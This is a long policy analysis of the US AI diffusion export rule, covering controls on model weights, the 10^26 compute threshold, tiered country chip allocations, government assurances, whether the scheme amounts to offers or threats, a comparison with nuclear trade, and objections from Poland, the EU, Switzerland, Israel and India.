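BIS required a licence to send controlled weights from the United States to any country. Companies headquartered in tier 1 could use the exception for allies instead. They could also keep the weights in a tier 2 country if the facility met the supplement's conditions on baseline security, AI cybersecurity and personnel. BIS would presume denial for end users headquartered outside tier 1, treating those from India and Switzerland the same way as those from China.

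An Emirati company validated as an NVEU could own 320,000 H100s and still face a presumption of denial if it applied for a controlled model's weights. A validated company could store such weights in tier 2 only at a facility that a tier 1 company owned or operated, so a local company could own the building if an American partner ran it.

The terms for an approved company working in a tier 2 country were roughly these:

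| Activity with a controlled model | UVEU from tier 1 | NVEU from tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training it | BIS's permission needed | BIS's permission needed |
| Holding its weights | Allowed in a secure facility | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Fine-tuning it | Up to 25% of original training operations | Same limit, but the company must first get access to the model |
| Using it through the developer's online interface | Allowed | Allowed |

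US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Applying this principle strictly to model weights would have disrupted American laboratories, which employ many people from tier 2 and tier 3 countries. BIS therefore exempted permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in tier 1. A Chinese researcher at a San Francisco laboratory could keep working with controlled weights, even though an application to export the same weights to a company in Warsaw would face a presumption of denial.

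### A threshold that rose with open models

BIS left open-weight models out of the rule because it judged that the economic and social benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong). This judgement was explicitly provisional and consistent with earlier advice from the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which had recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models and keep the option of restricting them later.

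There was also a legal reason. Export law generally does not cover published information, and a licence cannot control who receives a file that anyone can download. The supplement ends by stating that nothing in it prevents the intentional publication of weights, data or code. If an NVEU in Malaysia planned to train a very large model and publish it, this statement protected the publication but did not clearly permit the training.

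The exemption also affected closed models. BIS saw little point in restricting a closed model that was no better than one already on the internet, so it let the threshold rise. A closed model escaped control if its training had used fewer operations than the number needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The effective threshold was therefore

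threshold = max(10^26, N)

where N is the number of operations needed to match the best open model. Suppose that matching it takes 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 is then free of control, although it is above the original threshold. Developers could work this out for themselves from technical notes in the regulation or ask BIS for a ruling.

A Chinese company could have raised the threshold by publishing a strong model. The LessWrong post points out that DeepSeek and Qwen publish their weights, so their releases could have freed American closed models from control. The weight controls would still have applied to a closed model well ahead of every open one, which is the case BIS cared about most, so the post goes too far in calling them "largely symbolic" because of such exemptions. But the number of models they covered depended on the gap between closed and open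 models, which BIS did not control.

N is also hard to determine, because better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level. Suppose a new method cuts N from 3 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26. Read literally, the definition would bring the closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations back under control, though neither it nor the best open model had changed. The 10^26 floor stayed fixed, so a model trained with fewer operations than that would stay outside the controls, however efficient its training was.

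### Would the threshold have caught the models of 2026?

Evidence on this point arrived after BIS had dropped the control. The November 2026 rule removed item 4E091 from the control list, as Morrison Foerster report. About two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of what AI could do.

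The disclosure is unlikely to result from how the compute was counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. However, Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and he thinks Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded the threshold. The control might therefore have covered the strongest Claude models but missed others that had been at the frontier months earlier.

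Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Since June 2026, Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers. McCandlish also said Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors, so a similar model from another company might have exceeded 10^26. Anthropic cannot see its competitors' figures, and it has an obvious interest in describing itself as efficient. But its proposal would bring more of its own models under regulation, which makes its disclosure about training compute more credible.

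If a frontier model takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train, half the threshold, an NVEU with the 100,000 H100s allowed at the end of 2025 could train it in about two weeks, at 40% of peak speed, without breaking paragraph 7. Unvalidated buyers sharing the basic country allocation of 50,000 could do it in about a month if they pooled their chips. Even a single small-order buyer with 1,700 H100s could train a model that takes 10^25 operations in less than six months.

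These companies would also have needed methods as good as Anthropic's, and BIS's figures cannot show how many could have found them. Still, a company could have trained a model close to the frontier without breaking its promise. backslashN describes the same difficulty for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. A state that offers chips in exchange for restraint would need to define that restraint by what a model can do, or be ready to lower the threshold as methods improve. BIS could have lowered its figure by amending the regulation, but the automatic adjustment it wrote could only raise it.

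### What governments had to promise

According to the White House fact sheet, a government could double its country's chip allocation by aligning with the United States on export controls, technology security and clean energy. Each of these terms could be read broadly or narrowly. Alignment on export controls, for example, might mean copying all the American restrictions on China or only stopping smugglers at the port. Clean energy presumably referred to powering data centres, but the rule's operative text has no provision on energy.

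In AGORA's copy, the regulation mentions commitments by governments in only a few places. One passage lets BIS raise a country's allocation "pursuant to government-to-government assurances, as applicable". No passage specifies what the assurances must contain, what laws governments would need to pass, whether the assurances should be made by treaty or letter, who would verify them, or how long they would last. BIS gave companies more specific requirements, including how many minutes their guards had to respond to an alarm.

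This vagueness had some advantages. Countries differ in what they can offer, and a government may concede more in private than it would against a public checklist. Officials could also have asked more of a known transit point for smuggled chips than of Switzerland. But the vagueness also brought back the case-by-case bargaining that the rule was meant to replace. A government could not judge beforehand whether twice the allocation was worth what it would have to concede, and other governments would have had no standard for judging whether a state was keeping its commitments.

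Government commitments also affected company approvals, but the two passages on NVEUs conflict. Under the section on applications, assurances are optional and come from the government of the country where the company wants to operate. Paragraph 12 of the supplement requires an arrangement involving a tier 2 company's own government.

The two passages conflict only in part, because they can refer to different governments. If an Emirati company wanted to build in Kenya, paragraph 12 would require an arrangement with the United Arab Emirates, while the other section would let officials seek assurances from Kenya. A tier 1 company applying as an NVEU would need no arrangement under paragraph 12, though officials could still approach the host government. The conflict remains in the most common case, where a company builds in its own country. An "arrangement" may also have been something less than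 the "assurances" that earned a larger allocation, but the regulation defines neither term.

Paragraph 12 is the more specific on eligibility. If it applied, a government could block its own companies' access to the largest allowances by declining to negotiate. If either government later rescinded the arrangement, BIS could revoke the status of the NVEUs that depended on it and, "as appropriate", stop UVEUs from operating in the country. A company that met every security condition could therefore still lose its supply because of a dispute between the two governments.

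This was the only consequence the regulation set out if an arrangement broke down, and it fell on companies, some of them American. BIS set no penalty for a government that stayed in the arrangement but broke its commitments. The published text backed companies' duties with inspections, records and stated sanctions but included none of these for governments, although individual agreements could have added them.

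### The empty list

The list of countries with accepted assurances, in paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5 to Part 740, was empty when BIS published the rule, since governments had not yet had a chance to negotiate under it.

The list was still empty on 28 July 2025 in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), an online copy of the regulation. By then the Commerce Department had told its officials not to enforce the rule, so being on the list no longer benefited a country. It is possible but very unlikely that a country was added later. When BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, it stated in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule had "never been enforced". The White House had advertised larger allocations to governments in return for their assurances, but this exchange seems never to have taken place under the rule.

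## Whether lifting a restriction counts as a benefit

A government that gave its assurances and received a doubled allocation could have bought more chips than a similar country that refused, but possibly fewer than it could in 2024. The doubling looks like a benefit when compared with the other country's allocation, but like a partial recovery of lost access when compared with the government's own position a year earlier.

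The rule was a national security regulation. Calling it a benefit scheme is an interpretation, and BIS never described it that way. BIS did discuss benefits in the preamble, where it cited the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and argued that the world could not get the full value of advanced AI unless vetted foreign companies could obtain large quantities of chips or the models themselves. But it justified each limit and exception on grounds of American security, foreign policy or technological leadership.

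### What relief is

When the United States eases an export control on AI chips, it allows foreign buyers to purchase them but does not provide the chips or any money. The buyers still pay the price Nvidia sets.

Lifting a restriction differs from a transfer, in which the US government would supply chips or computing time itself, and from a subsidy, in which it would pay part of the price. It also differs from a right, which a buyer could enforce if officials refused. A government that gave assurances under the diffusion rule had no such right.

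Lifting a restriction costs a government much less than giving chips away, because it doesn't have to buy the chips and its own companies earn money from the sales. The main downside for the government is the security risk it accepts. But lifting a restriction is worth nothing to a state that cannot afford the chips or the electricity to run them. A higher ceiling would also have been worth nothing to a country whose companies planned to buy only 500 H100s.

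### The argument for reading the rule as a benefit scheme

The argument has four premises:

1. The United States controls a good that other states want.
2. By default, those states cannot freely obtain it.
3. They can obtain more of it if they accept certain conditions.
4. Accepting the conditions costs them something.

If all four are true, the United States gives access and gets something in return, so it seems natural to call the access a payment.

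The first premise is largely true, although the United States shares control with its allies. According to O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (Lawfare, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. The United States could set terms for the whole world only while these countries cooperated. The rule put Taiwan and the Netherlands in tier 1, so the partners it most depended on lost very little.

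BIS's own explanation is good evidence for the third premise. The preamble says the country allocations were meant to limit diversion and to "encourage such entities to meet the conditions" for validated status, so BIS set the default low partly as an incentive. The Carnegie Endowment commentary from January 2025 also interprets the treatment of approved companies as an incentive, since their chips did not count against the country's total.

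The fourth premise holds better for companies than for governments. A telecoms group that had to replace its Huawei equipment would have spent heavily to do so. BIS did not define the assurances that governments would have to give, so Switzerland might have had to promise little more than to keep policing its exports. In that case the United States would have gained almost nothing in return, and the extra allocation would have been closer to an acknowledgement that Switzerland was a low risk.

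That leaves the second premise. It was true of most tier 2 countries in January 2025 only because BIS made it true that month.

### Who needed a licence before 2025

The previous rule, issued in October 2023, took effect that November. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. According to the Federal Register, BIS would presume approval for destinations other than Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in one of those places.

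The Gulf states fell under this requirement. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, notes that the United Arab Emirates was in D:4 and in neither of the exempt groups. Saudi Arabia needed licences too, and a summary on the legal news site Mondaq also lists Bahrain, Armenia and Azerbaijan.

Many other tier 2 countries did not need licences before the rule. Poland, Switzerland and India were in A:5, and Singapore was in A:6. Israel was in D:4 and would have needed licences, but it was exempt because it was also in A:6. Brazil was in none of the three restricted groups. An ordinary Polish or Brazilian company could import, without a BIS licence, as many H100s as Nvidia would sell it.

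The diffusion rule ended this by replacing the list of country groups with the word "worldwide". This took away a freedom that buyers already had, which is the only reason BIS needed a clause for goods in transit. Under that clause, a shipment that had lost its licence-free status could still go ahead if it was already on its way on 15 May 2025 and arrived by 16 June.

Poland and the UAE show the difference:

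| Situation | Poland | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 until the diffusion rule | No licence needed | Licence needed; approval presumed; no published ceiling |
| Diffusion rule, no assurances | Licence needed for larger orders; ceiling of 50,000 H100s | The same |
| Diffusion rule, assurances accepted | Ceiling of up to 100,000 H100s | The same |
| After BIS declined to enforce the rule | No licence needed | Licence needed, as before |

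The last row follows from a 2026 paper by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that not enforcing the rule left the pre-2025 licence requirements unchanged. The table omits companies with validated status, which could far exceed either ceiling.

Poland would have been worse off under every version of the diffusion rule. Even if the United States had accepted its assurances and approved several companies, Polish buyers would have faced limits where they previously had none.

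The UAE's position is less clear. Formally it lost as well, because its earlier presumption of approval had no stated ceiling, while the one under the diffusion rule stopped at 50,000 chips. But G42 had still had to negotiate for months under the earlier presumption. Under the diffusion rule, Emirati buyers could have placed small orders without a licence, and G42 could have applied for validated status, though BIS had already opened that status to data centres in 2024. The UAE gained mainly from published quantities and fewer separate negotiations, which could help a lot when a company is planning a data centre several years ahead.

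Even this gain depends on where the comparison starts. The UAE had faced the general licence requirement for only about fourteen months when BIS published the diffusion rule. Compared with early 2023, both the UAE and Poland had lost licence-free access, though the UAE lost it sooner.

### Accepting a deal and gaining from it

A state can have good reason to accept an offer that leaves it worse off than before. Let *A* be the number of chips it can get if it accepts the conditions, *R* the number if it refuses, *B* the number it could have had at the baseline, and *C* the cost of the conditions, measured in chips it would give up to avoid them. The state should accept if

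A − C > R

but it gains from the scheme as a whole only if

A − C > B.

Suppose a country's companies want 120,000 H100s in larger orders by 2027, and none of them has validated status. They can buy 100,000 if the government gives assurances and 50,000 if it refuses. Giving the assurances is a burden equivalent to losing 10,000 chips. Accepting is then worth 90,000 chips, more than the 50,000 from refusing, so the government should sign.

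If the country is like Poland, its companies could have bought all 120,000 chips before the rule, so ending up with 90,000 leaves it 30,000 worse off. If it is like the UAE and realistically expected to win licences for 40,000 under the old system, the same 90,000 leaves it 50,000 better off. Both governments make the same choice for the same reason, so a long list of accepted assurances would not have shown that the countries on it had benefited.

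Many countries would have had no reason to sign. If a country's companies wanted only 20,000 chips, they could have bought them with or without assurances, so anything the country gave up to sign would have been wasted. Similarly, according to the Carnegie Endowment commentary, the rule mainly affected the few countries able to build major AI data centres.

A later Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), published a week before the main compliance date, referred to "leverage for country-to-country deals". Leverage requires only the first inequality, so the United States can have plenty of it over a country it has just made worse off.

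### Offers and threats

Philosophers have worked on this problem since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that conditional threats and conditional offers have the same form, in which the speaker will bring about some consequence if, and only if, the listener acts in a certain way. The difference is that a threat would leave the listener worse off than a baseline, and an offer would not.

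Under this method, a proposal is a threat if the outcome the listener likes less is worse than the normal course of events, and an offer if it is not. A robber's victim would rather hand over a wallet than be hurt, and people who keep their wallets do not normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A tier 2 government would prefer a ceiling of 100,000 chips to one of 50,000, so the lower ceiling is the one to compare. For Poland, the normal course of events was no ceiling, so the proposal counts as a threat. For the UAE, it counts as an offer if "normal" means the slow licensing of 2024, and as a threat if it means the open market of early 2023.

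Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", where "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can predict, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

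Losing the freedom to import chips is very different from being beaten, but the example shows a weakness in using predictions as the baseline. BIS had tightened its chip controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so by January 2025 a careful importer might have predicted more restrictions. If that prediction set the baseline, a government could make its threats count as offers by restricting trade often enough.

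The philosopher Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating a right. It is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable alternative. Under this test, the United States would have a fairly strong case that the rule was not coercive. States have long refused to sell sensitive technology, even to friendly countries, and American law gives foreign buyers no right to it. A tier 2 government's best legal argument would have come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which forbids most export quotas but makes an exception for essential security interests. Most buyers also had reasonable alternatives, such as small orders and rented computing power.

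Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as a baseline. As *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his essay, explains, a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is what remains without the proposer's contribution.

This seems to favour the United States, which could say that it had merely raised its price, but only if the government and its chip companies count as a single American seller. The companies, which lobbied hard against the rule, did not see it that way. Nvidia was willing to sell and a Polish company was willing to buy, so the sale would have gone ahead without the government's restriction.

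David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* describes the case closest to the diffusion rule. Zimmerman imagines an employer who kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island and then offers him a poor job there. The offer improves the worker's situation, but it is coercive because the same employer is keeping him from the better jobs at home. Another employer on the island who makes the same offer may be exploiting him but is not coercing him. By this standard, it matters a great deal that the United States had itself closed off the alternative Poland preferred.

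The United States can answer that governments also forbid people to drive until they pass a test, and few people consider a driving licence a payment or a threat. The test reduces the danger that justifies the ban. Many of the diffusion rule's conditions worked the same way. If BIS limited large clusters because someone might steal or divert the chips, a company with guards, tamper detection and a documented chain of custody had removed part of the reason for the limit.

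The answer is weaker for conditions that had little to do with the danger. Clean energy is the clearest case, because running a data centre on solar power doesn't make it harder to steal from. The encyclopedia's comparable example is a government that makes highway funding depend on unrelated laws. The less a condition has to do with the risk behind a restriction, the more the restriction looks like a means of extracting concessions. Removing Huawei equipment falls in between, since it could reduce the risk of spying but also served American commercial and diplomatic aims.

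The right baseline depends on what is at issue, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* attributes to Wertheimer. Predicting whether a government will sign requires only a comparison with refusal. But whether the scheme compensated the government for its promises depends on how signing compares with its position before the restriction. By that measure, the rule could have compensated some Gulf states, but it offered Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore and Brazil only a smaller loss than refusing would have brought.

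### How nuclear trade compares

Nuclear energy is the usual precedent for trading technology for restraint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The article does not oblige any country to sell a reactor to a particular customer.

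Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to have a cooperation agreement with the buyer's country before US companies can export a reactor or its fuel. The agreement must include inspections, a promise not to use the material in explosives, and a requirement for American consent before the country reprocesses the fuel or passes it on. The United States can demand its material and equipment back if the country tests a nuclear device. The President submits each agreement to Congress, which can pass a law to block it.

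The UAE went further in its 2009 agreement and gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. In return for this unusual promise, it secured an understanding that no other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons would get better terms.

Under both the diffusion rule and the agreement between the UAE and the United States, the supplier's government controls access, attaches conditions to the goods, treats some countries better than others and wants the buyer to stay out of the most dangerous activities. But the UAE and the United States negotiated and signed a text that set out what each side would do. A tier 2 government whose assurances were accepted might have received a letter of some kind, but its allocation would have stayed in a regulation that BIS could amend on its own.

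The baselines differ too. American companies have needed a government agreement to export reactors since the trade began in the 1950s, so the UAE's signature allowed a new trade. Poland would have signed to recover some of the chip trade it had before the rule.

O'Keefe, who otherwise uses the nuclear precedent, concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Restricting chips therefore takes more away from ordinary businesses, so the buyer needs a larger benefit to end up better off.

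Nuclear trade has also had disputes over baselines. In 1978, Congress imposed stricter conditions on nuclear exports, including those to existing customers. The United States later stopped supplying the fuel it had agreed in 1963 to provide for India's Tarapur power station. India had already built the reactors and saw the new conditions much as Poland could have seen the diffusion rule, as a loss of access it already had. A signed agreement makes access more like a payment, but only while the supplier keeps to the original terms.

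### Proposals to use chips as an inducement

O'Keefe published *Chips for Peace* in July 2024, six months before the diffusion rule. The title refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The paper proposes that member states regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to advanced chips.

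O'Keefe's plan keeps the reward separate from the restriction. The states that stood to gain most from AI would compensate the others for the cost of regulation, and the recipients would help decide how. The possibilities, nearly all of them transfers or subsidies, include subsidised access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and cash. The plan uses export controls only to keep outsiders from obtaining dangerous systems. The diffusion rule had export controls but no transfers, so the only reward it could offer was to loosen its own restrictions.

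One of O'Keefe's objections to the plan is that a state might accept its share of chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Benefits have to be generous enough to attract members without helping those who defect. Chip sales do help defectors, because the chips keep working after the buyer breaks its promise. Access to a model over the internet helps them less, because the provider can switch it off, but a cautious government will value it less for the same reason.

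Another objection is political. O'Keefe reports that some people in the Global South think benefit-sharing programmes such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's have fallen short of their promises. O'Keefe therefore wants likely recipients to take part in the design from the start, and procedures that restrain the most powerful members from acting alone. BIS instead fixed the quantities first and left governments to negotiate afterwards.

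In July 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) recommended another approach, in which the United States would support access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. A health ministry that can get a good diagnostic system from an American supplier, for example, has less need of a national cluster. This would suit states that want the services AI provides, but it would do little for a government that wants its own chips so that no foreign supplier can cut off its access.

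CNAS also recommended continued work with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to keep either from overtaking the United States in computing power. BIS had set a similar limit in the diffusion rule, whose preamble describes the country allocations as enough to develop any model "short of the frontier". A state that wants to catch up with the United States cannot do so under either arrangement, whatever it promises in return.

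## How countries were sorted and why many objected

In FR Tracker's copy of the preamble, BIS said it chose the eighteen foreign countries in tier 1 because their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology. It also said each country had an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to serve the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The White House similarly cited "robust technology protection regimes" and technology sectors aligned with American interests.

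A few pages later, when BIS explains the exception for model weights, it replaces the second reason, shared security interests, with a requirement that the ecosystem encourage firms to use AI in ways that "may have significant economic benefits". Poland would do well on a test of shared security interests and Switzerland on a test of economic benefit, but both were in tier 2.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not publish how it had measured either criterion, how any country had performed, or what an excluded country would have to change. Its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), refers only to "a set of allies and partners".

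Outsiders tried to work out the selection criteria from the list of tier 1 countries. The Carnegie Endowment commentary of January 2025 listed three kinds of country: the Five Eyes intelligence partners, countries with key roles in the AI supply chain, and close NATO allies. These categories fit most of the eighteen, but nobody could have predicted the list from them. Ireland was in tier 1 although it is not in NATO or the Five Eyes. Sweden, which joined NATO in 2024, was also in tier 1, while Poland, a member since 1999, was in tier 2. Of the United States' 31 NATO allies, 12 were in tier 1 and 19 in tier 2. BIS's older country groups don't explain the list either, since they put Poland in A:5 and Taiwan in the less favoured A:6. The obvious reason for Taiwan's promotion is that it makes the chips.

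BIS had a reasonable case for a short list, because Tier 1 status brought so much access that a mistake about one country could have done serious harm. But that risk was a reason to set high standards, which BIS could have published.

### Poland and the Baltic states

Poland's government objected within two days of the announcement. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said it showed that "the US Administration does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). His ministry told PAP that it had not been consulted. The White House had said that the rule followed ten months of engagement with foreign allies and partners, among others, but Poland may not have been one of them, or American officials may have talked to a different part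 of its government.

The timing was awkward for Gawkowski, who had told parliament the week before that Poland would become a European leader in building "AI factories". Visegrad Insight's *Poland's AI Ambitions Curbed by US Chip Restrictions* (2025) puts the country's AI programme at €1.2 billion. But Dariusz Standerski, one of Gawkowski's deputies, said that Poland used less than 10% of the new import limit and that the limit would not halt its AI development in 2025 or 2026, though he called it a long-term problem (Notes from Poland, 2025). *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, came to the same conclusion.

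Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the long-term problem more seriously. He read the rule as telling tier 2 countries to "forget about developing their own superintelligence". BIS would probably have agreed, since it had set the country allocations to permit any model short of the frontier. Sankowski was puzzled about how Poland had ended up in tier 2.

The Baltic states had even less reason to worry about quantities. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have about six million people in total, and their combined allocation was 150,000 H100s, or one for every 40 inhabitants, compared with about one for every 28,000 in India. *Trump Should Support European AI Allies*, a commentary by Chavez for the think tank CEPA, urged the new administration to announce at the Munich Security Conference that Poland and the three Baltic states had joined tier 1. It argued that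 this would reward loyal allies and encourage them to spend more on defence. Tier 1 membership would then have been a reward for military policy, which has little to do with a country's ability to prevent chip smuggling.

### The division of the European Union

The rule put ten European Union members in tier 1 and seventeen in tier 2. Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025), in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, point out that tier 2 included all thirteen countries that had joined since 2004. The other four were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. BIS may have had separate reasons for each of the thirteen, but it published none, so the rule appeared to divide older members from newer ones.

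The European Commission responded on the day of the announcement. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk", and said that unlimited sales to it served American economic and security interests. The two had already raised their concerns with the outgoing administration and looked forward to dealing with the next one. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) complained of unequal treatment among NATO allies and among EU members.

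The EU is a single market, in which goods are supposed to move between members as freely as within one country. A German company that bought chips under the exception for allies had to promise not to pass them to a company in Poland without BIS's permission. A Czech company that built in Dresden to avoid its country's limit would still have needed an American licence, though BIS would have presumed approval, while a German competitor there would have needed none.

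The rule probably did not breach EU law directly. The EU's treaties forbid member states to restrict exports to one another, with narrow exceptions, but they do not bind the United States. A German company that refused to resell a chip because of its promise to BIS would have been following the terms of its purchase, not a German law. The rule would still have divided the EU's market for an important product in a way that the EU had not chosen and could not change.

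The rule also prevented EU countries from pooling their allocations. The seventeen with allocations could together have licensed 850,000 H100s for larger orders, but Malta, for example, could not transfer its unused share to Poland. If several members had paid for a joint data centre in Poland that lacked validated status, all its chips would have counted against Poland's allocation.

### Portugal and Switzerland

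Portugal was left out of tier 1, although it was a founding member of NATO and its neighbour Spain was included. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) called this a mistake and blamed "optics, not facts". That claim about motive is hard to assess because the government gave no reasons that a critic could check. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, make a more useful argument. They support a tiered system but would have put the entire EU, Switzerland, Iceland and Israel in the top group, because they see little risk of smuggling there and an important market for American cloud companies.

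Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, told a Swiss newspaper that the categories were "difficult to understand" and that his government first needed to know the reasons for them: "Are they security concerns? Is it to slow down development in Switzerland?" (quoted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*). A government that does not know the reason cannot tell what to offer. Switzerland could have tightened its export checks if the Americans were worried about smuggling, but no assurance would have helped if they wanted to slow Swiss AI development.

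The Swiss non-profit CH++ estimated that the national allocation would cover about 16,500 of the latest chips, and that the country's twenty largest companies could easily use 60% of it. This overstates the problem, because each of those companies could also have placed small orders outside the allocation. Together, the twenty could have bought 538 million TPP that way in one year, which is more than 60% of Switzerland's three-year allocation. The allocation would have mattered only if a few of them wanted much larger clusters.

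Research computing was the other concern. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and by CH++'s count, replacing them one for one with the latest chips would take about 65% of the allocation. But the national supercomputing centre told Swissinfo that it had enough chips for now and was considering an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, years for which BIS had set no allocations. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI centre at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, made the more convincing complaint that nobody can plan five years of purchases without knowing whether the orders will arrive.

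### Israel and India

Israel helps develop the chips that it could no longer buy freely under the rule. Nvidia runs a large research centre there and Intel designs processors in the country, as Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* notes. Orit Farkash-Hacohen, who chairs the Israeli parliament's innovation committee, called an emergency meeting. She said the United States was signalling that Israel was "not aligned with its vision for AI and advanced technologies", according to Ynetnews' *Left out of the future*. That was a fair reading of the published criteria, because BIS had described tier 1 as the countries with aligned ecosystems, which implied that other countries' ecosystems were not aligned.

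At the same meeting, an official from the defence ministry said that Israel was in talks with the United States about how much flexibility it would have, and that the ministry was hurrying to buy chips before the restrictions took full effect. Buying early made sense because BIS counted licences against a country's allocation, and Israeli buyers did not need a licence until 15 May. By announcing the limit four months ahead, BIS gave governments a reason to stockpile, which got them more chips without having to promise anything in return.

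Israel's public plans were modest. According to Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?*, the Israel Innovation Authority wanted a supercomputer with 1,000 graphics processors. If these were H100s, it could have bought them all within one year through small orders, without a licence. Buying the same number of Nvidia's newer B200s would have required either a licence or small orders spread over two calendar years.

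India is the strongest case against a uniform allocation. Its government first planned to install 10,000 processors under the IndiaAI Mission, which was well within the limit, and *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* (Mathew, 2025) reports the view that the limit would therefore not affect the country. Private plans were much larger. *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission* (Outlook Business) reports that the conglomerate Reliance and Nvidia intended to build a 1-gigawatt data centre in Jamnagar. Each H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so a gigawatt would run about 700,000 of them. That is fourteen times India's basic allocation and more than twice what a single approved company could have installed by 2027.

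According to the Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), an Indian company with approved (NVEU) status could still have had 100,000 H100s in 2025, as many as xAI's Colossus, then the largest publicly known AI cluster. That would have let Reliance start building but not finish.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump launched a technology partnership called TRUST on 13 February 2025, without waiting for India to qualify for more chips. It promised a "Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure", which aimed in part to build more American-made AI infrastructure in India. Trump was committing to increase India's chip imports one month after BIS had limited them. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) describes a meeting that April of officials from both countries, companies and researchers. An executive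 from an American chip company expected India to exceed its limit soon, because the limit allowed only about 17,000 next-generation processors. The executive also warned that the 7% limit could affect American cloud companies that already had large operations in India.

The participants generally accepted the rule's aims, but they wanted the allocations to reflect a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. Poland's allocation was about one H100 for every 740 people, and scaling by population at that ratio would have given India about 1.9 million. BIS was trying to limit the size of clusters, and a large cluster is equally dangerous in a small country or a big one. A uniform figure was therefore defensible on security grounds, although it was a poor measure of what a country needed. Using "friendliness" would have made the ranking more openly political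 than it already was.

### Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states

The diversion criterion explains these countries' placement much better. The day after the announcement, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, defended the rule by saying that the chip controls had "all been about impeding" China's ability to build threatening language models, according to The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe Malaysia and Thailand as smuggling hotspots. Singapore is a regional base for companies that order chips for delivery elsewhere, so an order placed there is weak evidence of where the chips will go.

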